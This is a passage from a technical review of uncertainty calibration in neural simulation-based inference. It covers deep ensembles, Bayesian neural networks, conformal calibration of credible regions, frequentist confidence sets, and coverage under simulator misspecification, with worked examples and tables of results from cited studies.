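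The variance of the averaged posterior is never smaller than the members' average variance, and its expected log density at the true parameter is never lower than the members' average. Both facts are easy to prove, but neither implies higher coverage. Suppose a parameter can only be A or B, and the exact posterior gives A a probability of 90%. One network gives A 94%, so its 95% region has to include both values and always contains the true one. Another gives A 99.9%, so its region contains only A and includes the true value 90% of the time. Their averaged posterior gives A about 97%, so its region also contains only A, and the ensemble's coverage is 90%, compared with an average of 95% for the two networks.

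This example is artificial, but it shows that the improvement found by Hermans and colleagues is an empirical regularity and not a mathematical necessity.

### Using disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can also help check the posterior for a single observation, about which ordinary coverage tests provide little information. In *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) compute the KL divergence between every pair of networks' posteriors for that observation. If two of these posteriors differ greatly, they cannot both be close to the exact posterior.

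One test used five networks trained on 10,000 simulations of a one-parameter problem. The largest divergence between two of their posteriors was about 0.07. If both posteriors were normal and equally wide, their centres would be 0.37 standard deviations apart. In that case, if one were exactly right, the other's 95% region would cover the truth about 93% of the time.

They also varied the number of training simulations, n, on a two-parameter problem. The disagreement at first fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, then levelled off. They attribute the remaining disagreement to randomness in training, which more simulations would not remove.

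Alvey and colleagues stress that agreement between networks doesn't prove they are accurate, because they may all have converged on the same wrong answer. In the example with a reported width of 0.8, the average divergence between two networks is 0.39 if their errors are independent and zero if they share an error, even though each network is equally far from the exact posterior in both cases.

Error budgets based on ensembles have the same limitation. *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026), a particle-physics study, splits the total variance into the average variance within networks and the variance between their means. It uses the second term to measure errors from training and from the limited simulation budget, but this term would not include any error that the networks share. The study therefore also runs simulation-based calibration,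 and it treats errors in the detector simulation separately.

### Fitting the weights of the ensemble

An equal average gives a poor network as much influence as a good one. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, instead fit the influence of each network. Their method estimates a log ratio as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs:

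log r(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x).

It works in four steps.

1. Train the networks fᵢ, each on a separate part of the simulations or on a resample of them.
2. Freeze the networks and fit the coefficients wᵢ on a second set of simulations.
3. Use standard large-sample formulas to calculate the uncertainty in the coefficients.
4. Add the effect of this uncertainty to the usual confidence interval for the parameter.

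The last step is essential, because averaging log ratios doesn't widen a posterior the way averaging densities does. In the example with independent errors, an equal average of the log densities removes the error in the centre but keeps the standard deviation at 0.8 however many networks there are, so coverage reaches 88% instead of 94%.

The method has a stronger theoretical basis than a deep ensemble. With enough data, its confidence intervals have the right coverage if some weighted sum of the networks equals the true log ratio. Benevedes and Thaler concede that an exact match is exceptionally unlikely in practice, but they argue that it's enough for the remaining error to be small compared with the calculated uncertainty.

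They tested the method on two overlapping normal distributions and on simulated particle collisions, where they estimated the share of jets that came from quarks. They report that the intervals had the desired coverage. But the example with normal distributions used 25,000 samples from each distribution for training and the same number again to fit the coefficients, so these results are good evidence for the method only when simulations are plentiful.

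### A probability distribution over the weights

Delaunoy proposes Bayesian neural networks as an alternative to balancing when simulations are very scarce. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it with the training simulations. It makes a prediction by sampling many sets of weights from the updated distribution and averaging the posteriors they produce.

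The prior over the network's weights matters most when there are few simulations to update it. A common default gives every weight an independent normal distribution centred at zero. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried several widths for this prior on SLCP. None gave calibrated posteriors before training, so there was little reason to expect good calibration after training on a few simulations.

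They solve this by constructing, in two stages, a prior under which the untrained network returns, on average, the prior over the simulator's parameters.

1. They describe the desired behaviour as a distribution over functions f(θ, x), where f is the posterior density that a network might return. They use a Gaussian process, which gives the function's values at any set of points a joint normal distribution. Its mean is p(θ) everywhere, and its other settings control how far and how smoothly the functions can depart from p(θ).
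2. They adjust the mean and standard deviation of every weight until networks with randomly drawn weights behave like functions from this Gaussian process. They compare the two at randomly chosen pairs of θ and x. If the possible ranges of θ and x are known, this requires no simulations.

The paper proves that averaging over the Gaussian process gives perfect coverage, because the average is just the prior p(θ). On SLCP, the adjusted weight prior also came close to perfect coverage.

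This result covers only the untrained network. One can argue more broadly that exact Bayesian averaging would also have the right coverage after training, on average over many problems drawn from the weight prior. But a researcher has one particular simulator, whose posterior may look nothing like a typical draw from that prior. So the claim that trained networks remain conservative rests on experiments.

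### Approximating the weight posterior

Even with a good prior, nobody can compute the exact weight posterior for a network of this size. Delaunoy and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training chooses the distribution r(w) that maximises

E[Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ, w)] − T KL(r(w) ‖ p(w)),

where the average is over weights drawn from r(w), and p(w) is the weight prior. The first term rewards a good fit to the simulations, and the second keeps the weights close to their prior.

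Ordinary Bayesian inference corresponds to a temperature T of 1. The team also tried T = 0.01, which weakens the prior's influence. Dividing the objective by T shows that this is equivalent to counting every simulation 100 times, so ten simulations have the influence of 1,000. This helps the network learn faster but understates the uncertainty about its weights.

The fit also treats the weights as independent, a serious simplification that tends to make each distribution too narrow, as in the earlier example with two correlated parameters. Any conservatism at T = 1 may therefore come more from the prior than from an accurate weight posterior.

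### Coverage with as few as ten simulations

Delaunoy and colleagues tested the method on SLCP, Two Moons, Lotka–Volterra and spatial SIR, with budgets that started at around ten simulations. Most successful applications of simulation-based inference have needed at least a few thousand, according to Deistler and colleagues.

The table summarises the results for NPE, based on the median of three training runs.

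| Method | Coverage at small budgets | Information at small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Overconfident | On SLCP, the region excluded most of the plausible values |
| Bayesian network, T = 1 | Conservative, even with about ten simulations | Wide posteriors, with low density on the true parameters |
| Bayesian network, T = 0.01 | Sometimes overconfident, but on SLCP less so than a single network | Learned from fewer simulations than with T = 1 |

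At T = 1, the Bayesian network needed more simulations than the other methods to place high density on the true parameters, and it caught up only when the number of simulations was very large. A Bayesian version of NRE was more conservative than the NPE version but less informative for the same number of simulations.

With only ten training simulations, the averaged posterior has good coverage because it stays close to the prior, where it started. This is a sensible default for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid false exclusions, but it doesn't make ten simulations enough for a precise estimate.

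The tailored prior does seem useful, though. With normal priors on the weights, Delaunoy and colleagues had to tune the priors' width carefully to get comparable results on SLCP. A poorly chosen width led to bad calibration or prevented the network from learning.

They also measured where the width of the posteriors came from. The entropy of the averaged posterior, a measure of its spread, equals the average entropy of the individual networks' posteriors plus a term for the disagreement between networks. Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks both captured some disagreement, while balanced NPE widened the posterior of a single network. For the Bayesian network at T = 1, disagreement was low at the smallest budgets, rose as the networks moved away from the prior, and fell again with more simulations. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the networks have learned almost nothing, which is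 another reason not to treat agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### An expensive cosmology simulator

The most realistic test used simulations of how matter clumps in the universe. Producing 44,100 of them had taken over 35 million processor-hours, or about 800 each. The team inferred the density of matter and how strongly it clusters from 24 summary numbers, using up to 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing.

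On this problem, a single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and placed more density on the true parameters than the single network did. It needed only a few hundred simulations to produce informative posteriors.

But these results are for T = 0.01, because the team found that the Bayesian network performed poorly unless the temperature was below 1. At this setting, the network was sometimes overconfident on the benchmark problems. With only 200 test simulations, the team could detect severe overconfidence but not slight overconfidence.

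### Computing cost and the choice of temperature

Neither approach requires additional simulations for training, which is a major advantage when a single simulation takes hundreds of processor-hours. A five-member ensemble takes five times as long to train as one network. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) describes deep ensembles as accurate but computationally demanding, and approximations to the weight posterior that need less computation as less precise. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), storing more than a few copies of a network with billions of weights is unrealistic. Most networks for simulation-based inference are far smaller, so an ensemble is usually practical.

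The Bayesian network of Delaunoy and colleagues takes about as long to train as an ordinary one, but its predictions are slower because each one averages over 100 sampled networks. The experiments took about 25,000 GPU-hours in total, across many methods, simulation budgets and repeated runs. A researcher with one problem would need only a small fraction of that.

Choosing the temperature is harder. Delaunoy and colleagues recommend raising T if the posteriors are overconfident and lowering it if they are uninformative. This requires a coverage test, which is unreliable with only a few dozen simulations. With 20 test simulations, a network whose 95% regions cover the truth only 85% of the time still has about an 18% chance of showing at most one miss. When so few simulations are available, T = 1 is safer, even though the posterior may be barely narrower than the prior.

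## Can regions be resized after training so that coverage is guaranteed?

Penalties, ensembles and Bayesian networks change the estimated posterior, but none guarantees its coverage. A researcher who only needs credible regions can instead keep the trained network and resize its regions until they contain the true parameters often enough on held-out simulations. With a small correction, this guarantees average coverage however bad the network is. The guarantee doesn't hold for each individual observation, and resizing doesn't correct the posterior itself.

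### Reporting a different level

In the simplest method, which Delaunoy describes, the researcher tests the network's coverage at many credibility levels, finds the level at which coverage is 95%, and reports the region for that level as the 95% region. In the earlier example of a normal posterior with the right centre but only 70% of the right width, the 99.5% regions cover the truth 95% of the time, so the researcher would report those as the 95% regions.

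With unlimited calibration simulations, the adjusted regions would have exactly the right coverage. A finite set introduces two errors. The first is random, since a particular set may contain unusually few difficult cases. The second is systematic, since the researcher chooses the level to fit the calibration pairs, and the regions therefore cover those pairs slightly more often than new ones. Regions just large enough to contain the true parameter in 19 of 20 calibration pairs (95%) will contain it in only 90.5% of new pairs on average.

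### Split conformal calibration

Conformal calibration removes the systematic error. Statisticians developed it for prediction problems, and *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) applied it to neural posterior estimators. The standard version has four steps.

1. Train the network on some of the simulations and set aside n pairs for calibration.
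2. Choose a score s(θ, x) that is higher for less plausible parameter values, such as 1/q(θ | x).
3. Compute the score of each calibration pair and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new observation x, report every θ whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The proof requires the calibration pairs and the new pair to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same prior and simulator, and if the researcher fixed the score before looking at the calibration pairs. The new pair's score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The region R(x) contains the true parameter exactly when the new score is among the k smallest. If no two scores are equal, this gives

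P(θ ∈ R(x)) = k/(n + 1).

Because of the rounding, this is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument does not depend on the quality of the network.

Suppose there are ten calibration pairs and the target coverage is 80%. Each pair's score is the share of the estimated posterior that has a higher density than the true parameter, and the ten scores are 0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.51, 0.64, 0.77, 0.86, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. Eight of the ten are at most 0.93, so simple level adjustment would report the network's 93% region. But a new score is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven gaps below, between and above the ten scores. Only eight of these gaps are below the eighth score, so the average coverage is 8/11, or 73%. Conformal calibration uses the ninth score, because k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. It reports the 97% region, and its average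 coverage is 9/11, or 82%.

The next table compares the two methods for a 95% region (original calculation). The last column gives the range that contains the true coverage for 95% of possible calibration sets.

| Calibration pairs | Average coverage, level adjustment | Average coverage, conformal | Range across calibration sets, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 95.2% | 83% to 99.9% |
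| 100 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 90% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.6% to 96.3% |

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new data. With 100 calibration pairs, about 44% of calibration sets give regions whose true coverage is below 95%. Patel and colleagues overlook this when they analyze region size, applying the narrow band from 1 − α to 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) to every calibration set. Using more pairs reduces the variation in coverage between calibration sets, and they are easy to generate when simulations take little compute.

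A 95% region needs at least 19 calibration pairs, and a 99.9% region needs at least 999. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the region has to include every parameter value.

### Valid regions can be enormous

CANVI, the full procedure of Patel and colleagues, starts with several trained networks. It computes a cut-off for each, estimates the average size of the resulting regions, and keeps the network with the smallest average. This choice uses the calibration pairs, so they are no longer exchangeable with new data. CANVI therefore computes the final cut-off on a fresh set.

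On standard benchmark problems, Patel and colleagues set aside 10% of the simulations to calibrate a single NPE network and measured coverage on 1,000 new pairs. Coverage was close to the stated level throughout, and calibration took less than a second per problem. This coverage was expected given the guarantee, so their results on region size are more informative.

The sizes in the table come from two problems: inferring two parameters of a time series whose volatility changes, and inferring 11 properties of a galaxy from its spectrum. Three networks were trained for each problem, using the NPE objective, the VAE objective, and an importance-weighted version of the VAE objective. The sizes are comparable only within a problem.

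| Problem | Training objective | Coverage of 95% regions before | After | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | NPE | 92.6% | 94.9% | 0.75 |
| Time series | VAE | 4.0% | 95.0% | 1.32 |
| Time series | Importance-weighted VAE | 40.7% | 95.5% | 1.42 |
| Galaxy spectra | NPE | 95.3% | 94.6% | About 5 million |
| Galaxy spectra | VAE | 68.2% | 95.0% | Infinite |
| Galaxy spectra | Importance-weighted VAE | 92.5% | 95.1% | About 1.4 billion |

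Calibration raised the coverage of the VAE-trained network on the time series from 4% to 95%, but its regions were 77% larger than those of the NPE network. On the galaxy spectra, the VAE-trained network gave some true parameters so little density that the cut-off rounded to zero, and the estimated region size became infinite.

The last row shows that judging a network by its coverage alone can be misleading. Before calibration, this network's coverage was only 2.5 percentage points too low, yet its corrected regions were roughly 250 times as large as those of the NPE network. Both size estimates are very uncertain, but Patel and colleagues conclude that the corrected regions of the two VAE-type networks are too large to be informative.

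### Adapting the cut-off to the observation

With 1/q(θ | x) as the score, every region consists of the values whose density exceeds one common cut-off. Contrary to what Patel and colleagues state, this doesn't generally produce the correct highest-density region for each observation even if the network returns the exact posterior, because the correct cut-off differs between observations.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the exact posterior is normal with standard deviation 1 for half of all observations and 2 for the other half, but that the network now reproduces it exactly. A wider posterior has a lower peak, so using the same density cut-off for every observation removes more of it. The calibrated 95% regions then cover the truth 97% of the time in the narrow half and 93% in the wide half (original calculation). If the wide posteriors had a standard deviation of 10, the figures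 would be 99.4% and 90.6%. The network's own 95% regions had the correct coverage for every observation, and calibration made them less accurate while keeping average coverage at 95%.

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, propose two ways to adapt the cut-off to the observation. One, the CDF method, uses the score from the ten-pair example, which is the share of the estimated posterior with a higher density than θ. A cut-off of 0.97 therefore gives the network's 97% region, however wide the posterior is. The method is simple level adjustment plus the conformal correction. If the estimated posterior is exact, the method leaves its regions almost unchanged, given enough calibration pairs. They estimate the share from 1,000 posterior samples, which requires no further simulations.

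Their other method, LoCart, fits a regression tree that predicts the score from the data. The tree divides the possible datasets into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own conformal cut-off. This guarantees average coverage within each group if one set of calibration pairs builds the tree and another sets the cut-offs. To have more scores in each group, Cabezas and colleagues used the same pairs for both steps in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their results. They report that this had little effect on average coverage.

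They tested 90% regions on ten benchmark problems, with 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. Samples from the true posterior are available for these problems, so they could measure how much of it each region contained for each observation. With NPE, both methods came closer to 90% than the existing methods on eight of the ten problems. A single cut-off did best on Lotka–Volterra. With a diffusion model, LoCart was among the best methods on seven problems.

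With a total budget of only 2,000 simulations, LoCart did about as well as a single cut-off, and the CDF method was among the best on nine problems. The CDF method seems the better default for small budgets because it doesn't have to divide the calibration pairs into groups.

On at least six problems, the benchmark has true posterior samples for only ten observations, so these results are weak evidence about unusual datasets. LoCart's groups were also coarse, because each had to contain at least 300 of the 2,000 calibration pairs, which allowed at most six groups.

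Calibration can shrink regions as well as enlarge them. On Two Moons, the NPE network's own regions were too large, and LoCart reduced their average area from 0.069 to 0.051. On a problem with two overlapping normal distributions, the network's regions were too small, and LoCart increased the area from 8.1 to 9.9.

Cabezas and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, both methods reach the right coverage for each observation. For the CDF method, they assume that the estimated posterior converges to the exact one, which would also make the network's unadjusted regions correct in the limit. For LoCart, they assume that as the calibration set grows, each group's cut-off approaches the correct one for every observation in the group.

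### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every observation

Cabezas and colleagues explain that earlier theorems rule out exact coverage for every observation unless one makes strong assumptions about the distribution or accepts uninformative regions. This is because a finite number of simulations cannot exclude an exception in a tiny part of the data space.

Suppose a method uses 1,000 simulations in total, and let x* be a particular observation and θ* any parameter value, however implausible. Suppose also that a second simulator behaves like the first, except that datasets extremely close to x*, which occur once in a billion runs, always come from θ*. The chance that 1,000 simulations include such a dataset is at most one in a million, so the two simulators almost always produce the same training and calibration data.

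To have 95% coverage at x* under the second simulator, the region has to include θ* at least 95% of the time. Since it's impossible to tell from the simulations which simulator produced them, the region must include θ* almost as often under the first one. The same argument applies to every other parameter value, so each has to be in the region about 95% of the time. Reporting all parameter values 95% of the time and none otherwise would meet this standard, but such a region contains no information.

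Running more simulations can't guarantee coverage at every observation, because coverage could still fail on a set of observations too small for them to detect. The exact posterior's regions do have the right coverage at every observation, but certifying such regions requires an assumption about the simulator, for instance that the posterior changes smoothly with the data. The alternative is to guarantee only average coverage within groups that contain many simulations, as LoCart does.

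### Coverage for every parameter value

Conformal coverage is also an average over the prior, so it can be poor for particular true values. Frequentist confidence sets are designed to have the right coverage whatever the true value is. Jerzy Neyman's classical construction tests every possible value θ₀ separately, with a 5% chance of rejecting θ₀ if it is the true value. The confidence set contains all the values that pass. The true value passes its test 95% of the time, so the set contains it 95% of the time.

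In the earlier example with a standard normal prior and a single reading, the exact Bayesian 95% region covered a true value of 2 in only 78% of datasets. The usual confidence interval, which is the reading plus or minus 1.96, covers the true value in 95% of datasets, whatever that value is, but it is 41% wider than the Bayesian region.

With a simulator, the hard part is finding the cut-off for each test. A grid with 100 values for each of three parameters would take a billion simulations at 1,000 per grid point. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) proposed learning the cut-offs by regression instead. Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues developed this into a general procedure in *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021).

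1. Train a classifier, much as in NRE, and use it to compute a test statistic λ(x, θ) that is high when θ fits the data well.
2. Run new simulations at many parameter values and fit a quantile regression, which predicts for each θ the value that λ falls below 5% of the time.
3. For the real observation, keep every θ for which λ is at least the predicted value.
4. Run a third set of simulations and fit a regression that estimates the coverage at each θ.

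The last step can reveal parts of the parameter space where the sets cover too little, which an average coverage test would hide.

*Simulator-Based Inference with Waldo* (2022) introduces WALDO, a method that can use an existing posterior estimator, such as an NPE network, to produce confidence sets whose coverage doesn't depend on the prior. Its test statistic measures how far θ is from the estimated posterior mean, relative to the estimated variance.

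As with conformal calibration, a poor test statistic makes the sets larger but doesn't make them invalid, whereas errors in the quantile regression can. Dalmasso and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the stated level as the number of calibration simulations grows, provided that the regression converges to the true quantiles. They call their guarantees "finite-sample" because the real data may consist of only a few observations, or even one, not because a few simulations are enough. Their approach also relies on cut-offs that vary smoothly with θ, and WALDO needs an accurate and fast simulator.

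Correct coverage at every parameter value doesn't guarantee correct coverage for every observation. With some test statistics, the tests can reject every parameter value for an unusual dataset, which leaves the region empty even though one of the values must be true.

### What resizing leaves unrepaired

Laplante and colleagues point out that conformal and test-based methods calibrate regions without fixing a poor density estimate. In the earlier example of a normal posterior estimated with 70% of the right width, calibration corrects the 95% region, but the estimated density still gives a probability of 0.2%, instead of the correct 2.3%, to values more than two true standard deviations above the mean. A health ministry that used this density to calculate the expected cost of an extreme epidemic would underestimate it by a factor of more than ten. Calibration also leaves errors in the estimated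 means unchanged.

Some methods also try to correct the posterior samples. Cabezas and colleagues tested HDR recalibration, which uses the calibration pairs to resample the estimated posterior so that the density ranks of the true parameters are uniformly distributed. With the diffusion model, the method's regions missed the target average coverage on all ten problems.

Enlarging a region is also an inefficient way to correct a misplaced one. If every estimated posterior has the right width but a mean that is one standard deviation too low, the 95% region has to become 35% wider, and much of the added width is on the low side, where it adds little coverage. Calibration guarantees good average coverage, so that coverage is not evidence that the network is good. The sizes of the calibrated regions are a better basis for comparing networks.

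Patel and colleagues argue that average coverage can be enough when scientists compute posteriors for 10,000 or more objects, as astronomers often do. But the guarantee applies to the full set of objects, not to a selected subset. Among 10,000 regions at the 95% level, about 500 will miss the true value. Suppose astronomers follow up only the 600 objects whose regions exclude the value standard theory predicts. If the theory is right for nearly all objects, most of those 600 regions could miss the true value.

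The calibration pairs must also come from the same distribution as the data researchers apply the regions to, but real observations may not come from the simulator's distribution.

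## Does coverage survive when real data differ from the simulations?

Conformal guarantees no longer apply when real observations don't come from the simulator's distribution. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways coverage can then fail, which can occur together. The simulator may misrepresent how the parameters produce the data, so that even the exact posterior's credible regions miss the true parameters too often. Or the data may look unlike anything in the training set, so that the network's output may not resemble any posterior.

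### An exact posterior from a wrong simulator

Suppose an instrument takes 100 readings of a quantity θ. The simulator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading, and the prior is nearly flat. The exact posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the average reading, with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1.

But the real instrument also reads 0.2 too high, and the simulator leaves this out. On average the posterior is centred two of its own standard deviations above the true value, so its 95% region covers the truth with probability

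Φ(1.96 − 2) − Φ(−1.96 − 2) = 48%.

This worked example and the ones below are original calculations, not published results. The inference is exact, and every coverage test with fresh simulations would pass, because those simulations leave out the offset too.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the posterior narrows while the offset stays the same.

| Readings | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% region |
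|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2% |

No test of the readings alone can find this error, because the real readings look exactly like simulated readings of a quantity that is 0.2 larger. Ward and colleagues call a simulator misspecified only if no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the real data. This simulator is well specified by that definition, even though the 95% regions miss the real θ more than half the time.

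### Data unlike the training simulations

Other errors produce data that the simulator is very unlikely to generate at any parameter value. Methods that use the likelihood still give an interpretable answer. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, MCMC settles on the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to reality in KL divergence. Amortized networks lack this property. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), the paper on a software package for amortized inference, warns that their output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

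*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) shows this with a similar set of 100 readings. The networks received only the average and standard deviation of the readings. The standard deviation was nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2 in training, but extra noise in the test data raised it to about 2.2. The simulator treats the noise level as known, so the exact posterior depends only on the average and is still easy to compute. But NPE, NRE and neural likelihood estimation all gave highly inaccurate posteriors, and those from NPE and neural likelihood estimation didn't even overlap.

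A perfect network would also have been overconfident here, because the average of the noisier readings varies more than the simulator assumes. The exact posterior's 95% region contains the true θ only 62% of the time. To isolate the network's own error, Cannon and colleagues drew their test parameters from the exact posterior for the distorted data, so a perfect network scores 95% however wrong the simulator is.

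Their main experiments used this problem, SLCP and a model of stock-market volatility. For each, they took 50 simulated observations, distorted them at four increasing strengths, and tested networks trained on 1,000 to 100,000 simulations. As the distortion grew, the posteriors generally became more overconfident and varied more between networks that differed only in their random seed. On the volatility problem, where the distortion was a burst of unusually large price movements, no method had satisfactory coverage at every strength.

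Ensembles helped only partly, and some were less conservative than their average member. An optimizer designed to find solutions that generalize better helped in some cases and hurt in others. Simple approximate Bayesian computation held up well on the readings and on SLCP but not on the volatility problem. The SLCP result may be a poor guide to realistic errors, since the added noise, as stated in the paper, was more than ten times the largest spread the simulator can produce.

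Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a more ordinary problem, contaminated response times, in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, an extended version of a 2023 conference paper. They simulated data from a model of quick decisions with five unknown parameters, then replaced 10% of the response times with very fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of the two. They compared the network's posteriors with MCMC posteriors on 100 datasets of each kind. The detection score in the last column measures how unusual the data are relative to the network's training simulations.

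| Contamination | Median distance from the MCMC posterior | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

MCMC received the same contaminated data, so its posteriors may also have been wrong about the real parameters. The distances therefore measure only the error the network added.

### How far is too far?

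Networks can fail even on data that the simulator could produce. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained NPE on 1,024 simulations of a problem with ten unknown means, each with a standard normal prior and one reading with unit noise. When all ten readings were near 2, the estimated posterior collapsed to almost zero width. About 3% of simulated datasets are at least that far from the centre, so the network was already failing near the edge of its training data.

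Ko and Domke tested a different kind of extrapolation, in which the statistical model was correct but larger than any in training. The table gives the average distance from the target posterior.

| Test problems | Network alone | With importance sampling | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| More data points | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |
| More of both | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |

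Without reweighting, the network's estimate was 3 to 11 times as far from the target as MCMC's. Reweighting removed most of the error when there were more data points, but not when there were only more dimensions. When the simulator is wrong, reweighting can only bring the estimate closer to that simulator's posterior.

Theory is of little help in predicting these failures. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* splits the error at an observation into estimation error and error from extrapolating outside the simulator's range, but it bounds only the estimation error.

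### Detecting unusual data

Schmitt and colleagues propose a test that warns when real data differ from the simulations. NPE often uses a summary network to compress the data before estimating the posterior. Their method adds a training penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated data toward a standard normal distribution. The test then measures the discrepancy between the summaries of real and simulated data, and raises an alarm if it is larger than 95% of the discrepancies that arise by chance between sets of simulations.

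They tried this on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using data from versions of the simulator with one component missing.

| Missing component | Detected with one time series | Detected with five |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of public interventions | 99.8% | About 100% |
| Reporting process | 79% | About 100% |
| "Carrier" compartment | 63% | About 100% |

The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because Germany supplied only one time series, and the test fails to detect a missing carrier compartment 37% of the time when it has only one series. It would also miss any error that, like the 0.2 offset, leaves the data looking normal.

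The size of the detection score does not reliably indicate the size of the error either. In a test on handwritten digits, the network was given each digit's label and had to infer the writing style. Compared with familiar data, extreme styles raised the typical error from 0.12 to 0.90 and the detection score from 0.03 to 0.17. Digits absent from training produced similar errors, between 0.69 and 1.22, but scores above 2.

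There may also be a trade-off between detecting simulator errors and being robust to them. In a problem with two unknown means, a network with two summary statistics, the minimum needed, did not detect a wrong noise level, but its posterior means were hardly affected. With four statistics, the network detected the wrong noise level but made larger errors. Cannon and colleagues similarly found that giving the networks the standard deviation of the readings, which the exact posterior doesn't need, made every method less robust.

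### Modelling the mismatch

Robust NPE, a method from Ward and colleagues, assumes that each summary statistic may differ from what the simulator would produce. It measures this error in units of the statistic's standard deviation across simulations. Each statistic has a 50% prior probability of being nearly right, with an error of about 0.01 standard deviations. Otherwise, its error comes from a much wider distribution that occasionally produces very large values.

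1. Train an ordinary NPE network, and a second network that learns the distribution of the simulated summaries.
2. For the real observation, use MCMC to draw many "denoised" versions, meaning summaries that the simulator could plausibly have produced before the error.
3. Run NPE on each version and pool the resulting posteriors.

In tests on four deliberately distorted problems, with 1,000 observations each, robust NPE had more conservative coverage than ordinary NPE and tended to place more density on the true parameters. Training ordinary NPE on simulations with the same errors added worked almost as well.

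Robust NPE can also help identify how the data differ from the simulations. In one epidemic example, 5% of weekend cases appeared in Monday's count, and robust NPE identified the correlation between successive days as the statistic that didn't fit. Its posterior was much narrower than that of ordinary NPE, so its better results don't come only from widening posteriors.

But a general-purpose error model can make the posterior much wider when the data contain no cross-check. In the 100-reading example, suppose the average is the only summary, the prior has a standard deviation of 5, and the average reading is at the prior's centre. With the settings of Ward and colleagues, the 95% region would be about 16 times as wide as the exact posterior's. It would easily allow for the 0.2 offset, but only because nothing in the data rules out much larger errors.

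Robust NPE also needs a new MCMC run for every observation. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) proposes to avoid this by learning an error model that works with a shared network.

### Calibrating on real cases with known parameters

Labelled real cases, where the true parameter has been measured independently, can reveal errors that unlabelled data cannot. Suppose ten objects have known values of θ and the instrument takes 100 readings of each. The average difference between the readings and the true values estimates the offset with a standard error of 0.03. Subtracting this estimate and allowing for its uncertainty restores 95% coverage and widens the regions by only about 5%. This works if the offset is the same for new objects.

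In 2024, Wehenkel and colleagues developed RoPE, a method for more complicated mismatches. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains how it works. For each labelled case, RoPE runs the simulator at the known parameters and trains a network to give the real and simulated data similar summaries. It then matches new observations to simulations using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets of points that moves them the least overall. Each real observation receives a weighted set of similar simulations, and its posterior is the weighted average of those simulations' posteriors.

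*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out that RoPE needs the whole batch of test observations at once, so it can't process them as they arrive.

The evidence on RoPE's accuracy is mixed. *MA-SBI* (2026) tested it on SLCP with 500 labelled cases, using the same kind of classifier score as earlier benchmarks (0.5 is ideal). Two versions of RoPE scored 0.89 and 0.90. Increasing the batch from 12 to 200 observations improved both to about 0.86, still worse than ordinary NPE. But *MA-SBI* proposes a rival method and had to reimplement RoPE from its published description, so this is weak evidence against the original.

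*Mind the Gap* (2025), a particle-physics study, reports a better result. It used optimal transport to adjust the simulations using control data, and concluded that this corrected the mismatch well enough for inference.

Many fields have no labelled cases at all. Nobody can independently measure the dark-energy parameter in another universe, for example.

### Training on unlabelled real data

Domain adaptation uses real observations whose parameters are unknown. It trains the summary network h to make real and simulated data look alike, by minimizing

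−E[log q(θ | h(x))] + λ D(h(x), h(x_real)),

where D is the distance between the two sets of summaries. The network should then learn to ignore features that appear only in the real data.

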